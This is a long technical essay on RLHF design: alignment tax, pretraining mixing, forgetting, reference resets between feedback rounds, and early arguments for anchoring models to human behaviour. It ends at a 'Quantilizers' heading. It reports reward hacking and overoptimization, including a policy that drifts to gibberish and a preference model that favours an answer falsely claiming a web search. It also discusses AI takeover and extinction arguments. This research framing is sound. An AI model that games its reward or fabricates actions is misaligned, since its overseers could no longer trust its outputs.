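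Anthropic's results from the same year make the alignment tax look less inevitable, though they do not settle how large it must be. Bai and colleagues trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. RLHF sharply lowered the smaller models' scores. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised average zero-shot scores, gains the paper calls "alignment bonuses", and left few-shot scores about the same. TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was the only benchmark on which the large models' zero-shot scores fell.

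Anthropic apparently did not mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues list this mixing as a difference between InstructGPT's method and theirs, and their training details include no pretraining term. Their KL penalty was also too weak to have had much effect. However, half of the text in their context distillation came from the pretraining data. That may have protected some abilities before reinforcement learning began, but OpenAI's plain PPO models had also seen some pretraining text at the corresponding stage, and some of their abilities still declined.

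Bai and colleagues think model size explains much of their result, since larger models are less prone to forgetting. OpenAI's scores do not follow this pattern. The table shows how many points plain PPO lost on the few-shot tests relative to a GPT-3 model of the same size.

| | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

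The largest model lost the most on all three, although it was more than three times the size of Anthropic's.

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice, while OpenAI's largest losses came on tasks where the model had to write the answer, where a change of style matters more. At 175 billion parameters, PPO caused no loss on two tests where OpenAI's models chose between fixed answers. Few-shot accuracy rose from 61% to 71% on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and stayed at 94% on a sentiment test.

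The two papers report conflicting results on HellaSwag. PPO lowered the zero-shot score of OpenAI's largest model from 0.781 to 0.743, while RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models. OpenAI compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible continuations, whereas Anthropic listed the choices in the prompt. Bai and colleagues note that this format tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They also collected nearly all their feedback on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made training harder for the small ones. Neither team ran its method on the other's tests, so the cause of the difference is still unknown.

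Anthropic also applied its usual conversational RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, with almost no code in the prompts or comparisons. Small models became worse at writing programs, while large ones improved. The 52-billion-parameter model's success rate rose even when it had up to 100 attempts at each problem, so it had not simply become more consistent on problems it could already solve easily. The gains were modest, and adding a few coding examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. Still, the experiment shows that coding ability can survive RLHF, and even improve, when the training prompts rarely involve coding.

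### Later chat models

Other developers adopted the pretraining term with quite different settings. Alibaba used it to reduce the alignment tax in its first Qwen chat models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives a KL coefficient β of 0.04 and states that, with the team's reward model, this penalty was enough to prevent losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on tests of code and mathematics.

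OpenAI's KL penalty had failed most clearly on reading comprehension, so the protection such a penalty can give evidently varies between systems. Because the Qwen team also rescaled its rewards during training, its β cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's.

The *Qwen Technical Report* describes results with the pretraining term that are consistent with OpenAI's. The term worked only with much more pretraining data than reinforcement learning data. Too large a coefficient kept the policy from learning to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, and too small a coefficient barely reduced the alignment tax. The report gives no scores from runs with and without the term, so readers cannot judge the size of these effects.

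Shanghai AI Laboratory used far less pretraining text for InternLM2, a family of open models. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the volume was about half that of the reinforcement learning data, whereas OpenAI used eight pretraining examples per response. The pretraining coefficient was 0.5 and β was 0.01. The 0.5 may not be on the same scale as OpenAI's 27.8, because the coefficient's effect depends on how the training code averages the loss over tokens and examples.

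InternLM2's examination scores changed little during RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after supervised fine-tuning and 63.7 after RLHF. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 both times. The largest change among the five examinations was a drop of 1.8 points for the smaller model on AGIEval, a collection of admission and qualification exams. These results are consistent with the team's aim of preventing forgetting, but without a comparison run that left out the pretraining text, they don't show that the text was responsible.

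The team also included long pretraining texts from books and code repositories in both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, to keep InternLM2 able to handle very long inputs. Few chat prompts are tens of thousands of tokens long, so a KL penalty on ordinary prompts would do little to preserve this ability.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

More recent research suggests that reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities without a KL penalty or pretraining gradients. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning for some copies and GRPO for others, rewarding only correct answers and applying no KL penalty. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. The supervised models lost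 much more for the same improvement, especially when trained on mathematics.

Of the measurements Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured only on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition task that allowed cleaner measurements, it accounted for 96%. Reverse KL accounted for 93% in that task, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for no more than 58%.

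Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model learning from its own responses tends to find a solution close to where it started. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 60% of the time, solves it by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare method 10% of the time. If the reward is 1 for any correct answer, reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and leave the two methods in their old proportions, 75% and 25%. The resulting policy is 0.92 nats from the original in reverse KL. Supervised training on examples that all use the rare method would also produce a policy that is always right, but it would be 2.30 nats away. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from its starting point.

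Two more experiments support the idea that the distance matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the image task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less.

In a concurrent paper, Lai and colleagues had attributed the advantage of reinforcement learning to the way it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model only on its own correct answers. It forgot roughly as little as a model that also learned from its own wrong answers, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised training.

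InstructGPT does not fit the pattern well. At 175 billion parameters, plain PPO did worse than the supervised baseline on few-shot SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The comparison is imperfect because the PPO policy had gone through supervised training first and ended up better at the task labelers cared about. The rewards also differed. When every correct answer gets the same reward, a policy that is always right cannot increase its reward by changing further. InstructGPT's reward model scored some good answers higher than others, so the policy could keep increasing its reward by drifting further.

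The β experiment is harder to reconcile with these findings. If KL on the training prompts determined forgetting, a penalty a hundred times stronger should have restored most of the lost scores. But Shenfeld and colleagues found their correlation across runs with no penalty, and forcing KL down may not have the same effect as choosing a method that naturally keeps it low. They say they do not know why a larger change on the new task disrupts older abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

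Reinforcement learning can also undo its own progress. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that lost the ability to solve the kinds of problems they were still training on. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses are right or all are wrong. Once a model reliably solves a problem, that problem stops influencing training, and updates for other problems can gradually erode the skill. If the model then fails on every attempt, it again learns nothing from the prompt and may never recover the skill.

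To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training. They trained one copy of each model on the responses in their original order and another on the same responses shuffled. For each problem, they measured how far the final success rate had fallen below the best rate reached during training. Shuffling reduced this drop in all six combinations of model and subject. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on programming problems, the drop shrank from 12.4 points to 4.3, and the final success rate rose from 53.2% to 57.0%. Both copies trained on the same responses, so the order must have caused the difference.

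A team cannot shuffle responses before its model writes them, so Shen and colleagues tried replay. They stored the model's earlier correct answers and added a term to the objective that makes those answers more likely. Mathematically, this is the same kind of term as in PPO-ptx, with these answers in place of pretraining text. In the supervised experiments, replay reduced forgetting in all six cases and increased the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The average success rate on a single attempt rose in three cases and fell in three. In full reinforcement learning, replay also reduced forgetting, and single-attempt success rates were similar to or higher than with standard training.

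Replay uses only the model's own responses, so it does not keep the model close to human writing. It also covers only the tasks in the training set. With replay, a model trained on mathematics could retain old solutions, but it would need other data, such as the pretraining text used in PPO-ptx, to retain its ability in French.

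## Keeping or replacing the reference between rounds of feedback

As a policy improves, its responses resemble the reward model's training data less and less, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Many teams therefore run RLHF in rounds, each with fresh comparisons of the latest policy's responses. At the start of a new round, a team has four decisions to make:

- whether the reward model learns from the new comparisons alone or from all those collected so far
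- whether to train a new reward model or continue training the last one
- whether the policy starts from the last round's policy or from an earlier model
- whether to measure KL from the same reference model as before or from a more recent policy, which is a reference reset.

The choices of reference and starting policy are easy to confuse because a single run usually starts the policy as a copy of the reference. But the optimal policy depends only on the reference and the reward. The starting policy matters in practice because training stops before reaching that optimum, and a policy can't learn from kinds of responses it no longer produces.

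### Fixed references in 2019 and 2022

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model before the run began and retrained it 19 times during it. Each time, they attached a new random output layer to the original language model ρ and trained on all the labels collected so far. They collected new labels fastest at the start. When a share u of the run was complete, they aimed to have a share 1 − (1 − u)² of the labels they planned to collect during training, which is three quarters at the halfway point.

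The policy kept its weights throughout, and the KL penalty always measured its divergence from ρ. The team also rescaled each reward model on samples from ρ, so β kept roughly the same meaning across all 20 versions. On Reddit posts, 71% of the time labelers preferred the resulting policy to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's summaries. The style tasks had shown no such benefit.

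Bai and colleagues ran complete rounds at Anthropic, roughly one a week for about five weeks. In each round they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They call this "iterated online RLHF" but point out that they did not keep training the same model. They started every policy from the context-distilled model and measured KL from it, so drift could not build up from week to week and only the comparisons carried over.

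Bai and colleagues attributed their reward models' unreliability at high scores to a lack of data in that range, so the new comparisons were meant to teach the models to tell good responses from very good ones. Better responses were harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the context-distilled model's responses, but on only 67% of those collected from RLHF policies. Because RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, the team collected comparisons from several policies at once, including some from earlier rounds.

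The final policies beat the earlier ones, but they were also trained on about 20% more data with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. One policy learned from the original 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. The other learned from a set of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the context-distilled model, from rejection sampling and from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. All other settings were identical, so the gain came from the comparison data and not from a looser constraint on distance from the reference model. Some of the gain may reflect better labeling, because the team thinks its crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

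### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta collected new comparisons from annotators every week, eventually more than 1.4 million, using recent versions of the model so that the reward models would stay accurate.

Up to RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. It sampled K answers to each prompt from its latest 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned on the answers that its best reward model scored highest, as if they were demonstrations. It also fine-tuned smaller models on the large model's answers. According to *Llama 2*, each new version started "from the base model", which could mean the pretrained model or the supervised chat model.

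Returning to old weights does not necessarily keep a model's behavior close to the original, because the new version learns to imitate the last version's best answers. If fine-tuning reproduced the chosen answers perfectly and the reward model never changed, two rounds of picking the best of K answers would be equivalent to picking the best of K² answers from the first model. With K = 10, four rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 10,000.

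After RLHF-V4, Meta added PPO, starting from the model produced by rejection sampling. The reward included a KL penalty relative to an "original policy" π₀, with a β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Meta does not say which checkpoint π₀ was. It could be the pretrained model, the supervised chat model or the rejection-sampling model. If it was the rejection-sampling model, the penalty did not count drift from earlier rounds.

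Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on answers from RLHF-V2, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. A likely reason is that each version could learn only from the previous version's answers, so a skill that the reward model did not favor could fade a little each round. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data. Meta reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. The fix resembles the replay that Shen and colleagues later tested in reinforcement learning.

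Meta also looked for overoptimization by scoring its models with a second reward model, trained on public comparisons. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped.

### Resets in DeepSeek's models

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes an iterated version of the algorithm that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. The policy then trains for a fixed number of steps, and its responses provide new training data for the reward model. Before the next round, DeepSeek continues training the old reward model on this data, mixed with 10% of older data. DeepSeek's stated reason for the extra rounds is that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy.

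DeepSeek used resets again for R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps and set β to 0.001. Each step used 512 responses, so resets were about 205,000 responses apart. The rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was correct. There were no new comparisons or reward model, so each new round replaced only the reference among the four components.

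Liu and colleagues applied resets to long reasoning runs in 2025. According to the summary of their reasoning in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the KL penalty grows so large after enough training that it outweighs the reward, and progress stalls. Liu and colleagues therefore reset the reference when the reward stopped rising, which brings the measured KL back to zero and lets the policy move again.

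| | Data for the reward model | Reward | Policy starts the round as | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Old and new comparisons | Retrained 19 times | The current policy | The original model |
| Bai and colleagues | Old and new comparisons | New model each round | The context-distilled model | The context-distilled model |
| *Llama 2* | New comparisons every week | Updated as data arrived | The "base model"; for PPO, the rejection-sampling model | Not identified |
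| *DeepSeekMath*, iterated version | New data with 10% old | Last model, trained further | The last policy | The last policy |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | None | Fixed rules | The last policy | The last policy, every 400 steps |

### How resets change the optimal policy

Let π₀ be the original reference and suppose that each round reaches its optimum with the same reward. As the three-response example showed for two rounds, the exponents then add up from one reset to the next. After k rounds,

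π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β).

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The result is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/k, so ten rounds at R1-Zero's β of 0.001 would correspond to one long round at 0.0001. The match is only approximate for GRPO, which rescales each prompt's rewards as training proceeds.

The table continues the three-response example to four rounds, with β = 1 in each.

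| Rounds | Equivalent β in a single round | Share of excellent responses | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 89% | 0.49 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 0.08 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 2.98 |

By the fourth round, a team that tracked only the KL in its training objective would see almost no drift, although the policy had moved nearly as far from the original model as the rewards could move it. The values in the fourth column do not add up to those in the fifth because KL is not additive across rounds.

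The penalty limits how far the optimal policy moves when the reference is fixed, but only slows the policy down when the reference is regularly reset, since β/k approaches zero as the rounds continue. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about DPO in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Their iterated method keeps the original model as the reference in every round, whereas concurrent work by Hoang Tran used the previous round's policy. They observe that Tran's approach resembles a classic algorithm for maximizing reward with no KL term.

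The more often the reference is reset, the less the KL penalty keeps the model close to its original starting point. If the reference were reset after every update, the penalty would only limit the size of each step, like the KL penalty in the 2017 PPO paper.

When each round has its own reward model, the rewards add up:

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β).

This is the optimum for the average of all k reward models, again with a coefficient of β/k. Resets therefore preserve the influence of old reward models, including their mistakes.

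In the earlier gibberish example, a flawed reward model led to a policy that wrote gibberish 99.5% of the time at β = 1. Suppose labelers reject the gibberish, and a second reward model scores it 0, the same as a dull response. If the reference is still the original model, the optimal policy for the second round writes almost no gibberish. If the reference has been reset to the first-round policy, the optimal policy still writes gibberish 95.5% of the time, because the KL penalty now keeps it close to a reference that writes little else. The second reward model would have to score the gibberish at about −10 to reduce its share to 0.1%.

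Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping ρ as the reference while they replaced the reward model. Only the latest reward model affected the optimum, so an error in an earlier version could persist only if the policy failed to unlearn it.

### Four simulated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well policies recover from such errors. They extended Gao and colleagues' kind of simulation to four rounds, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the team then trained a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

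Repeating the cycle helped, mostly in the first three rounds, though some overoptimization remained under every method. In the first round, gold scores collapsed below zero once a policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive scores even at high KL. Training on all the comparisons so far, as Anthropic had done, worked best. Training only on the latest ones, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave lower gold scores. With the smaller reward models, averaging the models from different rounds still gave lower scores than training on all the comparisons.

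Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of starting the policy in each round:

- Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust. Whatever a policy had learned from a flawed reward model disappeared at the end of the round.
- Continuing from the last policy was the least robust. These policies overoptimized in the first round and again in the second, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their responses had also become less varied, which left less for reinforcement learning to work with.
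- Starting partway between the last round's initial and final policies, by averaging their weights, gave steady improvement on average. It did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized most, and it did not catch up with restarting, although larger reward models narrowed the gap.

Wolf and colleagues' averaging method measured KL from each round's starting policy, and they treat continuing from the last policy as its extreme case. Both methods thus changed the starting policy and the reference together. The starting policy probably mattered much more than the reference, because β was only 0.0001. At a KL of 200 nats, the penalty subtracted just 0.02 from the reward. The experiment is strong evidence against continuing from a damaged policy, but it provides little evidence about resetting the reference when the KL penalty is strong.

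Restarting has a drawback too, because the policy has to relearn in each round what it had achieved in the last. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far the policy can eventually improve.

### Resets compared with a lower coefficient

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a much stronger penalty and a reward model that did not change between rounds. The policies summarized Reddit posts. Another gold reward model, with 8 billion parameters, supplied the training comparisons and the final judgments. The current policy replaced the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the one that came with the post.

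| | Pythia, 1 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets produced large gains for three of the four models. By the formula above, a fixed reference with a smaller β should have done just as well. The team tested this on the smaller Pythia model by comparing resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which have the same optimal policy after five rounds. By step 1,200, the two policies scored similarly on the reward model used in training, as the formula predicts, but the policy with resets had a significantly higher gold score. No fixed β that the team tried matched the resets.

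A second control kept the original reference but reduced β in stages, to β/2 in the second period, β/3 in the third and so on. In every period, this schedule has the same optimal policy as the resets. It did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes, which the closed form does not describe.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply the reward changes around the policy. A policy sits on a sharp peak if a tiny change in its weights would greatly reduce the reward. They argue that such peaks are often errors in the reward model, because two nearly identical responses rarely differ much in real quality. The reward model is more likely to be right on a flat peak.

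Their measurements fit this account. Just after each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient was large. Once the reward had leveled off, further training made the gradient smaller and the peak flatter, and the reward model's predictions about the policy's responses became more accurate. The next round then started where the reward model was more reliable. This would explain why longer intervals between resets worked better, though they required more computation. It also suggests that resetting as soon as the reward stalls, as Liu and colleagues did, may be too early.

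The team adds a simpler explanation for the control with the falling β. A reset penalizes the policy for leaving the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original model does nothing to keep it there.

The mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. It assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens. A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, where this mechanism would offer no protection.

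Resets were also much less successful on a second task, following general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty. The figures were 27.1% and 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% and 52.8% at 3 billion. When the team repeated the whole pipeline twice more at 1.5 billion parameters, resets did worse than the KL penalty by 2.8 points in one run and better by 3.9 in the other. Penalizing large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, beat both methods at all three sizes in the main comparison. This supports the idea that flatness helps, but resets are evidently an unreliable way to achieve it.

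The two sets of experiments are compatible. Wolf and colleagues let policies drift hundreds of nats in a single round and then continued from the damaged policies. Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs with resets used a β between 0.2 and 0.4, so the policy moved less in each round. A reset makes the current policy the new reference, whether that policy is good or bad. Resetting is safer when the penalty within each round is strong enough to prevent overoptimization, or when people inspect the policy before it becomes the reference.

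### Averaged and combined references

Some methods are meant to let the policy move away from the original model without discarding that model entirely. Ackermann and colleagues describe Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the original model.

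They also tested TR-DPO, which resets the reference during DPO. In their summarization experiments, it did slightly better than ordinary DPO with the two Qwen models and slightly worse with the two Pythia models. They suspect that resets help DPO less because it has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

A team can also penalize the distance from two models at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, start from a conflict between PPO's limit on each update, which holds the policy near its current version π_t, and the KL penalty toward the original model π₀. As the policy moves away from π₀, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. He and colleagues replace the two limits with a weighted sum of KL penalties:

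β · [α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t)].

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Because each KL is an average of log ratios, the sum is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a single penalty relative to a combined reference:

ρ_t ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α).

A response is likely under this reference only if neither model gives it a very low probability. With α = 1 the reference is the original model, and with α = 0 it is always the current policy, which amounts to resetting the reference at every update.

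With intermediate values of α, repeated training can move the policy further than a fixed reference with the same β would, but only up to a limit. Suppose that each round reaches its optimum, the reward stays the same and the next round's reference combines the new policy with π₀. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β). Each later round keeps a share 1 − α of the previous exponent and adds another r/β, so the exponent approaches r/(αβ). This limit is the optimum for a fixed reference with a coefficient of αβ, whereas full resets have no such limit. In the three-response example with α = 0.5 and β = 1, repeated rounds approach the β = 0.5 optimum, with 89% excellent responses.

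Old reward models also lose influence, because their contributions shrink by a factor of 1 − α each round instead of staying in the sum at full strength. In the gibberish example with α = 0.5, the second round reduces the share of gibberish from 99.5% to about 0.3%, compared with 95.5% after a full reset.

He and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. PPO's responses beat the original model's 80.9% of the time. Replacing PPO's limit on each update with the combined penalty raised this to 88.4%, and using both raised it to 90.4%. In direct comparisons, these two versions beat PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time.

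Part of this gain could come from a weaker pull toward π₀, since only a share α of the penalty uses it as the reference. But the new versions also earned more reward than PPO at the same KL from the original model, and their lead grew as the KL increased. As in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, a reference that followed the policy gave better results than a fixed one at the same distance. The judge was a model, and He and colleagues did not measure whether human readers would notice the difference.

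## What the designers thought the anchor was for

Resetting the reference removes a fixed link to human writing. This matters little if the KL penalty is only meant to keep training stable, but a great deal if it is meant to keep an assistant close to the way people write. The early papers give their reasons for the penalty in a few sentences. Later researchers found more reasons for it in the same formula, and some arguments for staying close to human behavior are older than OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

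### The stated reasons

Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, and in the style tasks it helps define the task.

The first purpose follows from the formula, because subtracting β · KL adds β times the policy's entropy to the objective. It cannot have been the main purpose, because when the team tested an entropy bonus alone, the policy ended up producing varied nonsense.

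The second purpose comes from how the team trained the reward model. Its first comparisons were between samples from ρ, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. The team's other remedy, collecting new comparisons during training, helped with the Reddit summaries but not with the style tasks. Only the style tasks had a KL target, so one would expect this pattern if the two remedies can replace each other. Ziegler and colleagues suggest instead that the style tasks need very little data.

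The third purpose was to maintain "coherence and topicality" in the two style tasks. The team relied on the KL penalty for this because the instructions didn't ask labelers to judge whether a continuation made sense or related to the excerpt. Labelers judged mood in one task and the quantity and vividness of physical details in the other. For summaries, the instructions did ask whether the text made sense on its own and stated the important points accurately. The paper therefore limits this purpose to the style tasks. It would not apply to InstructGPT either, because its labelers judged responses as a whole.

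Ziegler and colleagues also report that labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The team called these results worrisome. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles. The team concluded that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality it had in mind. It planned to collect better data, in batches so that there would be time to check the labelers' work. It did not propose a stronger penalty or a return to supervised training. In the paper's conclusion, the team argues that supervised training alone cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that long dialogues make such mistakes more likely.

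Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT two anchors, a KL penalty to reduce overoptimization of the reward model and pretraining gradients to repair the lower scores on public benchmarks. In their introduction, they call the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely.

The designers had more confidence in imitating people they had chosen. When they discuss whose preferences InstructGPT reflects, they cite both the labelers' demonstrations and the labelers' comparisons. The demonstrations were therefore one source of the behavior OpenAI wanted, but the paper does not present the KL penalty as a way to preserve that behavior.

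Bai and colleagues say the least about what the KL penalty is for. They use PPO to stabilize training, then add a small KL penalty because earlier work had one, and remark that it might be unnecessary. "Minor stabilizer" is a fair description of so small a penalty, although they were writing about PPO when they mentioned stability. In their view the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, training a preference model and running RLHF.

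"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) treats KL more as a measurement than as a constraint. The Anthropic team hoped that the regular relation between reward and √KL would make training predictable enough to reveal unexpected behavior as it emerged. They also did not treat human writing as the standard to stay near. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers hired to compose the assistant's side of conversations about 57% of the time, though the paper warns that this may not carry over to real tasks.

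A test by Anthropic's researchers shows that staying where the reward model is valid is different from staying close to human writing. They wrote two answers to a question about American elections. The better one admitted to not knowing, while the worse one claimed to have searched the web and gave a subtly wrong account of the Electoral College. The preference model strongly preferred the worse answer, possibly because it had been trained only on responses written by models, not by people. A reward model is most reliable near the responses that labelers have compared. That region moves whenever a team collects comparisons from a new policy, so using an anchor to keep the policy there is compatible with resetting the reference.

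A current textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives another reason for the anchor, which is that developers want to keep the starting model's style. It adds that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, in which case the style no longer comes directly from a human writer.

### Approval and mimicry

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both OpenAI papers, had discussed imitation as a route to safe AI in blog posts in the mid-2010s. Neither paper gives the arguments in those posts as reasons for the KL penalty, and his authorship does not show that the teams had them in mind.

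One of Christiano's proposals was the approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, even if the overseer cannot see why the move is good, while an approval-directed agent plays the move the overseer would rate best. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gracefully. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, but it has no mistaken goal to pursue against the overseer's wishes. However, its decisions can be no better than the overseer can recognize, so Christiano wanted to give the overseer AI assistants.

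Approval resembles the reward r in RLHF, since a reward model predicts how people would judge a response. But approval gives no reason to stay near the starting model ρ, because an approval-directed agent takes the highest-rated action however unusual it is.

The argument for staying near ρ appears in the defense of mimicry that opens Christiano's *Against mimicry*. The defense considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. A copycat would not plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. Christiano regards this assurance as unusually simple, robust and easy to understand.

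He also answers several easy objections. A person can control the AI remotely, which produces actions in the right format even though the person does not share the AI's situation. If the person is bad at the task, the AI can imitate a person who has help from other AI systems. The predictor can use ordinary methods, such as a planning algorithm, to work out what plan the human would choose, so predicting a human need not be a roundabout way to solve a problem.

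His serious objection is that an AI usually cannot copy a person exactly, and the closest copy may be a bad one. Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

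With the direction of KL used in RLHF, a robot that always fails has a KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the person. A robot that always stacks slowly has an infinite KL, because the person never stacks slowly. Language models may face a similar problem when a contractor answers a question from knowledge that the model lacks, because the model can copy the confident tone more easily than the correct answer.

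Adding a reward changes the result. Suppose the reference gives slow stacking a probability of one in a million instead of zero. Always stacking slowly then has a KL divergence from the reference of 13.8 nats, 10.8 more than always failing. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a success needs to earn only 0.22 more units of reward than a failure to offset the extra divergence. Adding a reward is close to Christiano's own fallback of maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. He calls maximization the only response that is really understood, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because maximization has its own dangers.

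*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's attempt at a repair. He considers approval better suited to weak systems that are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation better suited to powerful systems that can imitate people successfully. A real system might fall between the two, able to manipulate people but unable to imitate them.

The fix is a game in which a person and an AI both attempt a task, and a second AI, the evaluator, guesses which of them produced each result. The person has to complete the task but otherwise tries to look like the AI. Training rewards the first AI only for looking like the person. In the block-stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly, so the robot could imitate a success. If the game works, the AI learns whatever both players can do in the same way. Only the person chooses actions for their effects on the world, which makes a carefully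 engineered catastrophe less likely. But the method takes a lot of human effort, and the person has to understand what lets the evaluator identify the AI.

GopherCite's reference model partly resembles this idea. DeepMind fine-tuned it on answers that a model had written and raters had approved, so a similar model could already produce answers like them. But the raters only selected answers, while Christiano's human player adapts to the AI.

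Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation much more broadly. They examine six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one first made by Christiano in 2016, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Their defense covers only systems that do nothing but imitate, so a policy that maximizes reward while staying near an imitator needs a separate argument.

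### Quantilizers

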